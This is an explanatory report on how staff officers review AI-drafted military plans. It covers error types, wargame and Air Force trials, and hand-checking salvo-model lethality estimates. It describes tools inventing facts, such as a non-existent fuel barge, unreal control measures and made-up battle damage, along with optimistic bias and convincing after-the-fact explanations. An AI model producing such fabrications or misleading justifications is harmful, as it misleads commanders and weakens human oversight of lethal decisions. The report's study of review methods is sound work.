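# Human Review of Military AI Planning Tools: Catching Errors in Lethality Estimates and Logistics Plans

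## What military AI planning tools produce and what their reviewers must catch

Military AI planning tools help a headquarters prepare and run an operation. They summarise orders, draft plans, estimate losses, track fuel and ammunition, and recommend targets. Many of the newer ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write by predicting likely text from patterns in their training data. The tools make mistakes, and armed forces rely on people to find them before anyone acts on a plan. These reviewers are usually staff officers, who plan on a commander's behalf and work under time pressure. Whether they catch a mistake depends a good deal on what kind it is and how much of it is visible in the plan.

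### Decision support and the person who decides

Such tools are called decision support systems, software that analyses information and recommends actions to a person, who decides. Armed forces had these systems long before AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The program follows a formula, so the same inputs always produce the same answer. AI versions instead learn patterns from large amounts of data, which lets them handle messier questions but makes it hard to trace how they reach an answer.

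Unlike a planning tool, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them with no further human action once someone has switched it on. Most of the public argument about military AI, and much of the rule-making, has concerned these weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on them does not extend to decision support.

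A planning tool normally has a human in the loop, meaning that a recommendation takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop the default runs the other way: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A ship's close-in gun, switched to automatic against incoming missiles with a sailor ready to halt it, works like this. Language models can sit on either side of the line. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, separates chatbots that advise, systems that suggest plans but cannot carry them out, and agents with authority to act on their own. (In looser use, and in most of what follows, an agent is simply a language model that someone has set up with instructions and documents for a particular job.)

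Human approval is a weaker check than it may seem, because the software has already shaped the decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a targeting analyst who receives a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm, then picks one and asks for strike options. Checking every entry on that list will not reveal a target that the software wrongly left off.

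### From order to plan

Military staffs plan in a set order. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides the work into four steps and proposes a role for AI in each. It describes a design rather than a working system, but it gives a reasonably accurate picture of where AI tools fit into planning.

Planning begins with mission analysis, in which the staff reads the order from higher headquarters and works out what it has to do. A standard order consists of five text sections (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal), so a language model can extract the stated tasks and propose implied ones. For example, an order to seize a hill may imply securing the road to it first. Meanwhile, intelligence officers map the terrain and the enemy. In the design by Park and colleagues, a generative model also uses enemy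 doctrine and terrain to estimate where undiscovered enemy units probably are. Solid lines on the map mark observed units and dashed lines mark estimates. If the dashes are lost when someone copies the map into a briefing, readers can mistake estimated units for observed ones.

Next the staff develops courses of action, which are the candidate plans it compares for a mission. Software can produce far more of them than tired officers can.

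The staff then wargames each course of action, move by move, against what the enemy will most likely do. Someone must adjudicate the moves, which means deciding their results, such as how many ships sink or whether a bridge survives. Some games use tables and dice for this, and others rely on an umpire's judgement. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, describes a game of the second kind in which AI helped to write the responses to students' moves. A language model can also take over most of the umpire's job. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, by Williams, Joyce, Lavenski and colleagues, describes a November 2025 wargame in which an agent wrote 800 to 1,200 words of adjudication per turn. Each adjudication contained a narrative, a table of losses, new unit positions, the state of fuel and supplies, intelligence findings with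 confidence intervals, and suggestions for what the commander most needed to know. One loss estimate gave friendly surface ships an average attrition of 25 percent per engagement, with a standard deviation of 5 percent. A reviewer might have to check any of the 100 to 200 such data points that a single turn could contain.

Finally, the commander compares the courses of action on likely success, expected losses and how trustworthy the predictions are, and chooses one.

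Errors in the early steps of this sequence carry into the later ones. Park and colleagues want the highest precision in mission analysis because a misread mission leads to flawed courses of action, which a wargame may then test thoroughly against the wrong problem. Staffs short of time also run the steps concurrently, so a correction to the mission analysis can arrive after others have built on the mistake.

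### Systems in use in 2026

Four American systems matter most here. Maven Smart System, from Palantir, combines intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that its users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. It also cites a Pentagon official who said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting too, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), an article named after the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Army Vantage, also from Palantir, is the Army's data-analysis platform, where officers can build their own planning agents. Donovan, from Scale AI, gives staffs language models for drafting courses of action and analysing an adversary, including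 on classified networks. GenAI.mil is a general portal to commercial models (Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT) for back-office work and other tasks.

The model behind a planning tool can change without any change to the interface. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. By September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). What an officer has learned about one model's typical errors may not apply to its replacement.

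Many of the tools are also built in-house. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that about 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel have used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them almost daily, and that users had built 100,000 agents with it by the spring. During the Iran war, technical experts sat with operators at US Transportation Command, which moves forces and supplies around the world, and prototyped dozens of apps, according to *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). Five students and instructors built the staff college's wargame in little more than a week, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*. A colleague may well have written a tool's instructions and be able to answer questions about them, but reviewers still need to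 test the tool.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model can work on only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. The window has to hold the instructions, the documents, the conversation so far and the answer in progress. The staff college's agent had a window of 128,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), or a little under 100,000 words of English. Many newer models have much larger windows, but the orders, annexes, manuals and stock records of a real operation can exceed those too.

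Retrieval is the usual way round this. The tool searches a store of documents and tables for passages that seem relevant to the question and copies them into the window. The model does not have anything the search misses. Platforms such as Vantage also convert raw documents into structured entries, which are easier to search and take up less room. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes a set of agents that divided the reading. One received the whole scenario, and a second received only the basic order, the intelligence annex and the relevant doctrine. A third combined what those two had written. A fourth turned the result into a briefing without access to the original documents, so it could not check whether an earlier agent had misread the order.

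Once the context window is full, the model writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of the text before it. The same process produces sentences that restate a retrieved record and sentences that merely fit the pattern, and the two read alike. The answer can also vary between runs. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) repeated a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot on another day and got a different list of suggestions for no apparent reason. They used an older model, but most tools still choose among likely continuations partly at random.

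Numbers deserve particular suspicion because the model may copy a figure from a table, calculate it by writing and running a short program, or simply generate one of a plausible size. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, found that language models in Army War College experiments could not reliably calculate or remember information beyond the context window, and lacked real geographic reasoning. The games they describe date from July 2025 and used GPT-4o, which newer models far surpass. Many current tools can run code, but the finished text does not show whether they did.

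In the staff-college wargame, for example, Williams and colleagues report hundreds of Monte Carlo iterations within each turn. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats the same engagement with fresh random draws to find how widely the results vary. Yet their list of the wargame's five components includes probability tables but no simulation program. The platform may have supplied one. If it did not, the standard deviation of 5 percent did not measure anything. Reviewers could settle the question with a log of the code and its inputs, but not by rereading the adjudication.

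### Six kinds of error

Suppose a task force has to supply an island garrison for ten days. The garrison burns 60,000 litres of fuel a day. A language-model tool drafts a supply plan that contains six errors, each of a different kind.

The plan lists 400,000 litres of fuel at the island's depot. The tool correctly retrieved a genuine record, but the entry is four days old and the garrison has burned 240,000 litres since. This is an example of *wrong or stale input*, which also includes figures that were never correct, such as one a clerk mistyped.

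In a plan for three escorted cargo ships, the escorts are expected to shoot down 14 of 20 incoming missiles by firing one interceptor at each. The arithmetic is correct for a 70 percent hit rate, but that rate is a *wrong parameter* because it comes from trials against a slower missile. Against the enemy's missile the hit rate is 50 percent, so ten missiles would be expected to get through instead of six.

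The plan gives a total requirement of 500,000 litres for ten days at 60,000 litres a day. The correct total is 600,000 litres, so this error is *wrong arithmetic*.

A logistics plan can contain a *broken constraint*, meaning that each movement is possible by itself but the combination is not. For example, a plan might have three cargo ships unload on the same morning at a pier with two berths.

To make up the fuel shortfall, the plan includes a barge from a neighbouring port, with a name and an arrival time, but the barge does not exist. This is an *invented fact*, usually called a hallucination, which is a factual claim in a language model's output that the model's sources or the real world do not support.

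Finally, the plan has the ships leaving at noon. On the first day of planning, the commander ruled out daylight sailings, but the conversation grew so long that the ruling dropped out of the context window, an error called *lost context*. A gap in the instructions can have much the same effect. Weist and Kepley traced the missing risk assessments in their agents' briefing to instructions that had not asked for them.

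A careful reader can catch the arithmetic error by hand if the plan prints the daily rate and the number of days beside the total. The noon sailing is also visible in the plan, but only someone who remembers the ruling or has it written down will recognize the mistake; an officer who came on shift this morning will miss it. The timetable shows three ships arriving at the pier together, but the plan may not list the number of berths. The reader then needs either local knowledge or a constraint checker to catch the clash. A constraint checker is ordinary software that tests a plan against fixed rules such as stock, capacity and travel time.

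The other errors are not visible in the text. The old stock figure looks like a current one unless the tool prints its date, and someone has to call the depot to be sure of it. Checking the 70 percent figure takes a specialist who knows which missile the trials used. Reviewers have to look for the barge in the port's own register, because a model that can invent a barge can also invent a reference for it. Polished output makes these errors harder to catch. Kane and Chaudhry warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates invite too much deference, and a barge with a name and an arrival time invites the same deference.

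Correcting an obvious error can also leave a reviewer too confident about the rest of the plan. The draft plan subtracts 400,000 litres in the depot from a requirement of 500,000 and ships 100,000. A reviewer who spots the bad multiplication will raise the requirement to 600,000 litres and the shipment to 200,000, and may even find a real barge to carry it. But the depot holds only 160,000 litres, so the island will have 360,000 in all and the garrison will run out after six days.

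## What happened when officers checked AI plans in trials

Since 2025, officers have checked AI-written plans in staff-college wargames, a brigade exercise and a series of Air Force experiments. They have described many of the errors they found, but the number they missed is unknown because no one in these trials planted known errors in a plan and counted how many the officers caught.

### The November 2025 wargame

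The most detailed account comes from the US Army Command and General Staff College, which prepares mid-career officers for staff work. On 12 November 2025, two groups of 16 student officers wargamed plans they had spent three days developing. They played the staff of a joint task force in the Indo-Pacific that had to break through a major adversary's defences and reopen the sea lanes despite threats to its supplies and networks.

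None of the students had used AI professionally before that academic year, and they had only two hours of training in writing prompts and overriding the output, so much depended on how the organisers had set up the agent. Its context window held the whole scenario, joint doctrine, handbooks on the enemy and tables of missile probabilities. Because language models reason poorly about maps, the organisers laid a lettered and numbered grid over the map and located every unit by its square. The staff entered its moves in a spreadsheet, the synchronisation matrix, whose first column always listed the phase, grid square, unit, task and purpose. Templates set the format of the answers. Earlier versions without these aids had lost track of the context or favoured the friendly side, according to *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*.

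In each turn, the staff sections first filled in their rows of the matrix. An operator sent the rows to the agent with a short prompt, and the agent returned its adjudication. The officers then huddled for 60 to 90 seconds to validate it. They could ask the agent to explain or recalculate a result, and they corrected whatever they thought was wrong before starting the next turn. The cycle took 15 to 25 minutes.

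The two groups completed nine full turns in under three hours, plus part of another on the contamination of a logistics hub. Manual teams working at the same time finished two at most, and many finished only one. Williams and colleagues call this a fivefold increase, but nine is the total for both groups, while two is the most any one manual team finished. If the groups played separately, each averaged four and a half turns, a little over twice the best manual team. If all 32 officers shared one game, a fair comparison would require knowing the size of the manual teams, which the article does not give. The U.S. Army's press release uses another baseline, about two turns per exercise day in dice-driven games. It also misdescribes the 128,000-token window as "128,000 different data points", a plausible error that human editors missed.

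### What the officers overrode

An override is a person's change to or rejection of a machine's output. Williams and colleagues write that officers intervened repeatedly, and they mention these cases:

- Officers raised enemy lethality when the agent underestimated how densely the adversary would fire its missiles. They also corrected loss estimates that were too optimistic.
- They compared probabilistic results with the missile tables, which put the probability of kill (the chance that one shot destroys or disables its target) between 10 and 38 percent, depending on the target.
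- They enforced a rule that logistics nodes, such as depots, could not move unless someone had ordered it.
- They apparently added the effects of cyber operations, although the sentence about this is garbled.
- When the conversation outgrew the context window, they restored the lost context with a prepared prompt.

In most of these cases the officers had something to compare the output with. An officer with the matrix can see that nobody ordered a depot to move, and one who remembers the previous turn can tell when the agent has failed to account for it. The officers could also check the output against the missile tables, but the agent had used the same tables. A match therefore showed only that the agent had applied the tables properly, and the check would have missed any error in the tables themselves.

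All the reported corrections to loss estimates also made the battle harder for the friendly side. This fits the optimistic bias the organisers had seen in earlier versions. Underestimating a salvo is a serious mistake because a ship can stop only a limited number of missiles at once. But officers on guard against optimism might have left an excessive loss estimate uncorrected.

In the sixth turn, the agent identified a critical fuel shortage at an intermediate staging base that the students planning sustainment had missed. Williams and colleagues credit its ability to track consumption across contested sea routes in more detail than officers can manage under time pressure. If the shortage was real, this is the article's best argument for having such a tool, because it means officers and the tool can check each other's work.

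However, the article does not describe anyone confirming the shortage. By the sixth turn the agent had been reporting on fuel and supplies for five turns, so a mistake in an early turn could have grown into a shortage that existed only in its records. A hand count of the opening stock, deliveries and consumption would have shown whether the shortage was real.

Two instructors and four students wrote the article, and the students had helped to build the agent. They knew the tool better than anyone else, but they also wanted the college to adopt AI wargaming in every planning exercise from the 2026–27 academic year. They give no count of errors caught or missed. They report that the AI-assisted groups identified 40 percent more risks and branches (alternative courses a plan might take) than the manual groups, but they don't give the underlying numbers. The AI-assisted groups also played at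 least twice as many turns, so they would have found fewer risks and branches per turn. Senior observers, whom the article does not name, rated the final plans comparable to the work of an experienced theatre headquarters.

### Time to read the output

A more basic reason to doubt the checking is that few officers can have read a whole adjudication during a huddle, let alone checked it. Huddles lasted 60 to 90 seconds, long enough to read 240 to 360 words at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. An adjudication was 800 to 1,200 words long, which takes between three and five minutes to read.

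The officers may have read the text outside the huddle, since a turn lasted at least 15 minutes, though they spent some of that time entering the next moves. They may also have divided the text, with one officer checking losses and another fuel. If sixteen officers had split a turn's 100 to 200 data points equally, each would have had about 6 to 13 points and roughly 5 to 14 seconds for each, which is enough time to notice a depot in the wrong grid square but not to look up a stock record. Officers who read only their own part can also miss contradictions between parts. If a convoy turns back in the narrative but the fuel table counts its cargo as delivered, each officer may find nothing wrong.

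The Army War College ran a much slower game, which War Room describes. The instructors decided the outcome of large battles themselves and used a language model to estimate losses for major units and draft a detailed report. One instructor briefed the students on the main results immediately, while the others prepared the report, which followed 30 to 60 minutes later. The model occasionally hallucinated, and the instructors edited out the errors they found. The delay gave them time to read the draft, and they had settled the main result before the model filled in the details. Questions such as how far an aircraft carrier can sail in 72 hours still kept coming up, because the players had no agreed list of figures.

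AI can also increase how much people have to read. In Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), Thad Weist, an instructor at the Command and General Staff College, describes a two-week exercise in which 61 students played a division staff and an agent played the corps headquarters above them. Intelligence and executive summaries rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, but with the agent they averaged 20, which takes 25 minutes to read at 300 words a page. By the third day the organisers were feeding the agent's summaries back into it for reference, so a false damage report on Monday could become source material for Wednesday's plan.

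A single medical service officer with no expertise in intelligence collection or in directing artillery and air strikes ran the corps cell. Weist considers it a success that AI let this officer produce guidance in those fields. He also warns that models generate plausible but made-up battle damage, and that people under time pressure may accept it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

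The same pattern appeared at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, where Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, found that students were more likely to use a language model outside their own speciality. An Army artillery officer was much keener on it when an exercise made him a sustainment or information planner. Students working in their own field saw less need for it and often found its answers redundant. This is a sensible way to learn an unfamiliar job, but it means that people rely on the tool most where they are least able to spot its mistakes.

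### Officers who changed their minds

The Command and General Staff College ran another AI wargame, which three of its instructors and students describe in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*. For the first course of action, the staff gave the agent a detailed prompt that listed every friendly action. The results kept favouring the friendly side, and the officers had to intervene often. For the second, they ran two agents in parallel, one with the detailed prompt and one with only the main effort and key tasks. The staff considered the results from the shorter prompt far more realistic.

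The article attributes this to too much detail restricting the model's reasoning. A long description of one side's intentions, with no equivalent for the enemy, may also read like the story of a successful operation. Either way, the officers were correcting results one at a time when much of the problem was in the prompt.

By contrast, more structure improved the AI's performance in *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*, a NATO trial held on 28 November 2025. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases. In the first, AI played an entire wargame alone and produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. In the second, people played with AI assistance, and the model taught the rules well but applied them less accurately. In the third, the organisers put the rules into a structured format, and the model followed them much better and gave clearer adjudications.

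The two results are compatible because NATO gave the model structured rules that applied to everyone, while the college's detailed prompt covered only the friendly side's moves. NATO's announcement contains no error counts, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The first phase is still a useful warning, because a reviewer who judged that game by whether its story made sense would have passed it.

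In the third turn of the college's game, a friendly battalion of three companies had to fix (hold in place) an enemy force of more than five. The agent left the friendly battalion with 75 percent of its combat power and cut the enemy to 40 percent. The officers thought this far too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The agent replied that aircraft, attack helicopters and artillery were all fully available and that it had applied their effects according to the doctrinal tables. The officers realised they had been assuming much weaker support, and accepted the result.

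They then reran the turn with different assumptions. Friendly combat power fell to 70 percent with weak close air support, 65 percent with weak artillery and 55 percent when both were weak. The article concludes that the agent's original logic was sound.

The reruns support a narrower conclusion. They show that the agent responded to its inputs in a sensible direction, but an agent that greatly overrated artillery would have produced the same pattern. Its explanation is weak evidence as well, because a language model can write a convincing account of a figure that it reached in some other way. The obvious test was to have someone work out the result from the tables by hand, and the article does not mention one. The officers may have been right to change their minds, and finding the hidden assumption was certainly useful. It is also possible that they talked themselves out of a correct objection.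 (At the Army War College, Wilcox and Metcalf saw one planner defer to the machine even after the team had found the flaw in its plan.)

### Drafts compared with human staff work

Weist and Kepley's mission-analysis experiment, in which the chain of agents drifted from the original order, also compared AI with a human staff. Fourteen students did the analysis the usual way, while two others built agents to produce the same briefing. The human staff needed about five hours, although the stages listed in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* add up to five and a half. The AI team needed two hours, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products. The human staff therefore spent about 70 person-hours, and the AI team spent about four.

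The AI team's two hours include no stated time for review. The human staff's total includes half an hour of rehearsal, and 14 people working together will have caught some of one another's mistakes. The comparison may therefore be between a staff's finished briefing and an unchecked draft.

Weist and Kepley scored the AI briefing at 60 percent "equivalence" to the human one, rising to 90 percent without the slides that relied on visuals. The intelligence section scored only 30 percent, mainly because the agent could describe maps and diagrams but could not draw them. A score of 100 percent meant an exact match with the human product, so the score is a poor measure of accuracy. If the students and the agent misread the order in the same way, the agent would get full marks, while finding a task that the students missed could lower its score. Weist and Kepley thought the AI's problem and mission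 statements were clearer than the students', but they do not name an independent grader.

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI under more realistic conditions, in an exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. Three of its staff officers described it for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. The brigade produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each. For one of them, the lead planner stood at a map and talked through the operation for 20 minutes while a tool transcribed him. Another tool turned the transcript into a draft order in the correct format within half an hour.

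The drafts contained wrong unit names and inverted phase lines, the lines on a map that a force uses to coordinate its advance. They also included plausible control measures (other boundaries and points for coordinating movement) that did not exist in the original order. Some travel times were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. The three officers write that any of these errors could have led to units failing to meet or troops firing on their own side. The section chiefs caught the errors, which the officers attribute to training and discipline.

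The staff's division of work probably also helped them catch errors. The commander and planners had built the concept themselves, without asking AI for courses of action, so they knew what the order should contain. A chief who has heard the plan explained can recognise an inverted phase line at once, but that advantage disappears when the AI also generates the plan. The officers could list only the errors they had noticed, so their account cannot show how many others reached the battalions.

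### The Air Force's DASH trials

The Air Force has published more figures than the Army, from a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Each 2025 trial focused on one decision made by battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025), battle managers first work through a scenario with their usual tools to provide a baseline, and software teams then spend two weeks writing AI tools for them. The squadron that hosts the trial analyses the results.

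In DASH 2, held in July 2025, six companies and one military team built tools to match available weapons to targets. According to Major General Robert Claude, the AI generated 10 plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. He also told reporters that some of the AI plans were not completely viable, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* includes his example of a tool that might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud, which the sensor cannot see through.

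DefenseScoop reports that some DASH tools gave inaccurate answers because the Air Force had not supplied them with weather data, something a person would take into account without being told. A plan made without that data can still include a real weapon that is within range and suits the target, so a reviewer has to think of the weather to reject it.

The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was more positive. It reported that the software was about as accurate as the human teams and that, in one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. This is compatible with what Claude said, because people make mistakes too.

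Even when accuracy is equal, the burden on the reviewer can differ. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. If 70 percent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each of the 6,000 would need almost 17 hours. In practice, the tools ranked their options and battle managers chose from the list, so it mattered a great deal whether the tools ranked bad solutions low.

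The published speeds measure how fast the plans appeared and leave out this checking. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the trial's director, Colonel John Ohlund, says the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold difference from the number of plans per minute. If an officer spent two minutes checking each of the 10 AI plans, the review alone would take 20 minutes, longer than the human staff needed to write three plans. DefenseScoop's reporter also saw developers sitting beside the battle managers, who could therefore ask them about odd results, but a wartime headquarters is unlikely to have developers on hand.

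DASH 3, in September 2025, gave American, Canadian and British operators a harder task. They had to devise courses of action that combined several kinds of force, for example to protect a disabled Navy vessel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools produced plans in under a minute, and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. The operators typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

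These figures compare the best tool, at 97 percent, with the operators in general, at 48 percent. A fair comparison would match the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew, but Henley gives no scores for the other tools or for individual crews. The Air Force, which organised the trial and wanted the programme to succeed, also judged the plans, though it had no obvious reason to favour any one company. Neither Henley's article nor Ohlund's later interview with Breaking Defense explains what counted as viable or whether the judges knew which plans came from machines.

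Ohlund described other limits in the same interview, published in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators and the AI tools received the same 20 or so pages of background, including the chances of various missiles and jammers defeating a target, but the operators forgot or misremembered some of it. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up all the data and adapted the written guidance so that its software could use them. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and devising courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

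Ohlund also said that his team had seen no hallucinations. This is encouraging, but the tools were working from a short set of documents that people had already verified, and a real headquarters has far more material in far worse condition. The 97 percent figure is also not evidence that the tools had learned to handle the weather, because the simulation could not fully include it and the organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on, so a plan that the judges called viable may still have needed work.

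The published results do not give the share of unviable AI plans that the operators rejected, which is the most important figure for judging human review. The 48 percent figure is a discouraging sign. Recognising a bad plan may be easier than writing a good one, but someone who does not know what a jammer can do will struggle to do either. After DASH 2, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. A tool that suggests ships and satellites to an Air Force crew may give the crew more options, including some it cannot check.

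By 2026 the Air Force had begun to link the tools. In a May trial, one tool identified possible targets or threats, another matched forces to them and a third generated courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a battle manager whose team could now complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take. The article gives no accuracy figures, and the Air Force was still analysing the data. Linking the tools makes accuracy more important, because each one builds on the last. If each of three tools were right 97 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 91 percent of the time. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that measured the crews' performance in real time at another DASH in July, but gives no viability rate for the plans.

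### Judges who did not play

In most of these trials, the people who judged the AI had also built it, used it or organised the event. A wargame by the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University separated some of these roles. NATO defence attachés played against an AI playing Russia. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports that the AI's moves were then assessed by both the attachés and outside experts on Russia who had not taken part. The outside experts had no stake in how the game had gone and had not spent hours getting used to the AI's style. But they were judging whether its behaviour was plausible, and a plausible move can still rely on a wrong missile range or a port that cannot take the ships.

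The Air Force intends to use AI for both sides of its wargames. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, as saying that its tools for exploring friendly courses of action apply "equally well" to the enemy's. An AI opponent could test a plan far more often than human players have time to. But if both sides use the same model, they may share its mistakes. If the model underestimates missile salvos, as the staff college's agent did, the friendly side will bring too few interceptors, and the enemy side may never fire enough missiles to expose the shortage.

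## How to check a lethality estimate

A lethality model predicts the losses a weapon or force will inflict. Models of missile combat at sea need especially careful checking because losses do not rise in proportion to the number of missiles. A fleet that loses no ships to one salvo may lose half of them to a slightly larger one.

A reviewer should first find the source of each parameter, then recompute the result by hand, vary the most uncertain input, and compare the estimate with an independent model or with past battles. The first three checks need little more than the tool's inputs and a calculator. The reviewer should then record any change and the reason for it.

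### The salvo model

The salvo model predicts ship losses from missiles fired, missiles intercepted and hits needed. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, gives this equation for a force of A ships attacking a force of B ships:

ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

ΔB is the number of defending ships that the salvo puts out of action. Each attacker fires α well-aimed missiles, each defender can destroy b₃ incoming missiles, and it takes b₁ hits to put a defender out of action. ΔB cannot be less than zero or more than B, the number of defending ships.

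Suppose five attackers fire at six ships. Each of the six can stop four missiles, so together they stop 24, and the attackers put a ship out of action with every two hits. (These numbers, like the others in the worked examples below, are invented.)

| Missiles per attacker | Missiles in the salvo | Hits | Ships lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 35 | 11 | 5.5 |
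| 8 | 40 | 16 | 6 (all) |

The defence can stop 24 missiles, and each missile beyond that hits and adds half a ship to the losses. Going from five missiles per attacker to six makes the salvo 20 percent larger and the losses six times as large. Real defences miss some missiles before they reach their limit and stop some after it, so losses probably rise less abruptly. Even so, an estimate that puts the salvo just below the defence's limit deserves much more suspicion than one that puts it far below.

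### Find the source of each parameter

Every number in the equation needs a source, a date and a definition. The definition is easy to overlook. Hughes's α counts only well-aimed missiles, the ones that would hit if the target did nothing, whereas an intelligence report may count all the missiles a ship can fire. If each attacker fires eight missiles and six are well aimed, α is six and the defenders lose three ships. Someone who enters eight will predict the loss of the whole force. The definition of a loss matters too, because Hughes counts ships put out of action and estimates that sinking one takes two to four times as much ordnance.

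A mismatch of this kind spoiled part of a well-known test of one of the combat models that Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, built from historical battles. The model got tank losses wrong by about 80 percent. According to *Validating Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models* (Lawrence, 2017), the model's inputs covered all kinds of armoured vehicles, but the losses it was supposed to match covered only tanks.

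Next, a reviewer can ask who chose the values. At the US Naval War College, military and scientific experts meet to discuss the best available data and agree on probabilities for common engagements. These probabilities go into look-up tables. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, prefer this method to computer models whose assumptions are buried in the code. They work in the college's wargaming department and are defending its methods. But they have a point, because a reviewer can ask the experts why they settled on a number, even though the experts could all be wrong.

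The missile tables in the Army staff college's wargame have a less certain origin. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* attributes their kill probabilities to "derived salvo equations". But a salvo equation needs the missiles' effectiveness as an input, so the figures must also rest on trials, combat records or somebody's judgement, and the article does not identify which. The officers' comparison of the agent's results with these figures therefore does not show whether the tables themselves are accurate.

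### Recompute the result by hand

A hand calculation catches plain arithmetic errors. It also forces the reviewer to find out which assumptions the tool used, because the same inputs can give very different answers under different ones.

The way attackers distribute their fire can change a lethality estimate even when every parameter stays the same. Hughes assumes that the attackers spread their missiles equally over all the targets, and he notes that this is not necessarily their best choice. If each ship can defend only itself, 25 missiles spread over six ships arrive about four to a ship, and the defence stops nearly all of them, so the loss is half a ship. If the attackers aim the same 25 at four ships, at least six missiles reach each one, two get past its defences, and all four ships are out of action.

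Timing can matter just as much. In one of Hughes's examples, three aircraft carriers face two. If the three strike first, they put both opponents out of action without loss. If the two strike first, only one of the three survives to reply. If both sides launch before either strike arrives, the larger force wins but loses two carriers. A reviewer therefore needs to know who fired first to recompute a result properly.

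A third assumption is independence. Suppose a ship fires four interceptors at one incoming missile, and each has a probability of kill (Pk) of 25 percent. The chance that all four fail is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 32 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 68 percent. This calculation is valid only if one interceptor's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail. If all four depend on a single radar, they may all succeed or all fail depending on whether it tracks the missile properly. In that case, the chance of stopping the missile is 25 percent.

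The expected number of successful interceptors is one whether the interceptors fail independently or together, so the average doesn't show which case applies. Reviewers have to ask what the interceptors share, such as a radar, a data link or a tired crew.

The same problem can affect a whole fleet. In a longer version of his equation, Hughes multiplies each side's defensive fire by a factor between 0 and 1 for the alertness of its crews. At 80 percent alertness, the six ships in the example stop about 19 missiles instead of 24. The fleet then loses almost three ships to a salvo of 25 missiles, instead of half a ship.

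### Vary the most uncertain input

Changing one input at a time shows how much each one affects the estimate. In the case of five missiles per attacker, if a ship can take three hits instead of two, the expected loss falls only from half a ship to a third. If each ship can stop three missiles instead of four, the loss rises from half a ship to three and a half. A reviewer with only ten minutes should therefore check the defence and the size of the salvo rather than how much damage a ship can take.

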